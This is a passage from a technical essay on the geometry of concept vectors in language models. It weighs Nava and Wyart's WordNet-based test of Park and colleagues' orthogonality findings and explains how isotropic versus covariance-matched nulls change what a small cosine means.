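Nava and Wyart built word vectors from this curve alone and computed concept vectors from them by Park and colleagues' method, again with 70 percent of the words. The cosines between ℓ_parent and ℓ_child − ℓ_parent were close to zero but not exactly zero, as they were for Gemma. Their baseline also used random parents, so it has the weakness described above.

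This comparison removes the language model but keeps the hierarchy, since the vectors come from distances in WordNet. It therefore undermines the inference from right angles to a mechanism for controlling concepts separately, but it cannot count against the claim that Gemma's unembedding reflects a hierarchy. Nava and Wyart go further and conclude that function does not drive this organization. Their result shows that co-occurrence is enough to produce the angles, but the angles in a language model could still have another cause, and the theory does not cover how transformers train.

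Their account also predicts that the main directions of variation among related words should separate broad groups before narrow ones, so that organisms divide into plants and animals before animals divide into birds and fish. Arbitrary vectors would not be expected to show this order. To test the prediction, Nava and Wyart took WordNet subtrees of 15 words and measured how far the leading k directions in the data overlap with the predicted ones. Full agreement scores 1, and arbitrary directions score k/15 on average. Both Gemma's unembeddings and vectors computed from actual word counts scored well above a baseline that shuffled the vectors among the words.

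### When a small cosine is large

In high dimensions, a cosine near zero may mean nothing, but it is also a mistake to dismiss a cosine because it looks small. The critique treated joy and sadness as perpendicular and found this odd for semantic opposites. Park pointed out that the plot behind this claim used vectors for sadness and for all emotions together, but none for joy. When he computed the joy and sadness vectors from the critique's word lists, their cosine was 0.2246.

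The cosine of 0.2246 is about ten standard deviations from zero under the isotropic null in 2,048 dimensions, although the corresponding angle of 77 degrees looks close to perpendicular on a plot. The cosine is also positive, as Park and colleagues' theory predicts for two child concepts of "emotion".

Rejecting the isotropic null does not make the value remarkable, though, because ordinary activations can easily have such cosines before whitening. In the earlier example with 1,000 dimensions, ten of which carry half the variance, the typical cosine between two covariance-matched random vectors with mean zero is 0.16, compared with 0.03 for isotropic vectors. A cosine of 0.2 would be more than six standard deviations from zero under the isotropic null but barely more than one under the covariance-matched null.

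Whitening removes this difference, because a random vector with the whitened vocabulary's covariance is isotropic. But the whole vocabulary is a poor reference for two lists of English nouns, which may resemble each other just because they are English nouns. Words that appear in both lists would raise the cosine further. *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, the version of the post that prints samples of the lists, has "displeasure" and "disdain" under both anger and disgust. The cosines between the critics' nonsense categories would be a better baseline for joy and sadness, preferably with lists that overlap as much as those two do.

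Park and colleagues' final paper, published in 2025, also relies on the isotropic null when it calls the shuffled vectors' cosine of −0.2 "highly nontrivial" in a high-dimensional space. Under that null, the value is nine standard deviations from zero, but random vectors produce it once 70 percent of the words are drawn separately for parent and child.
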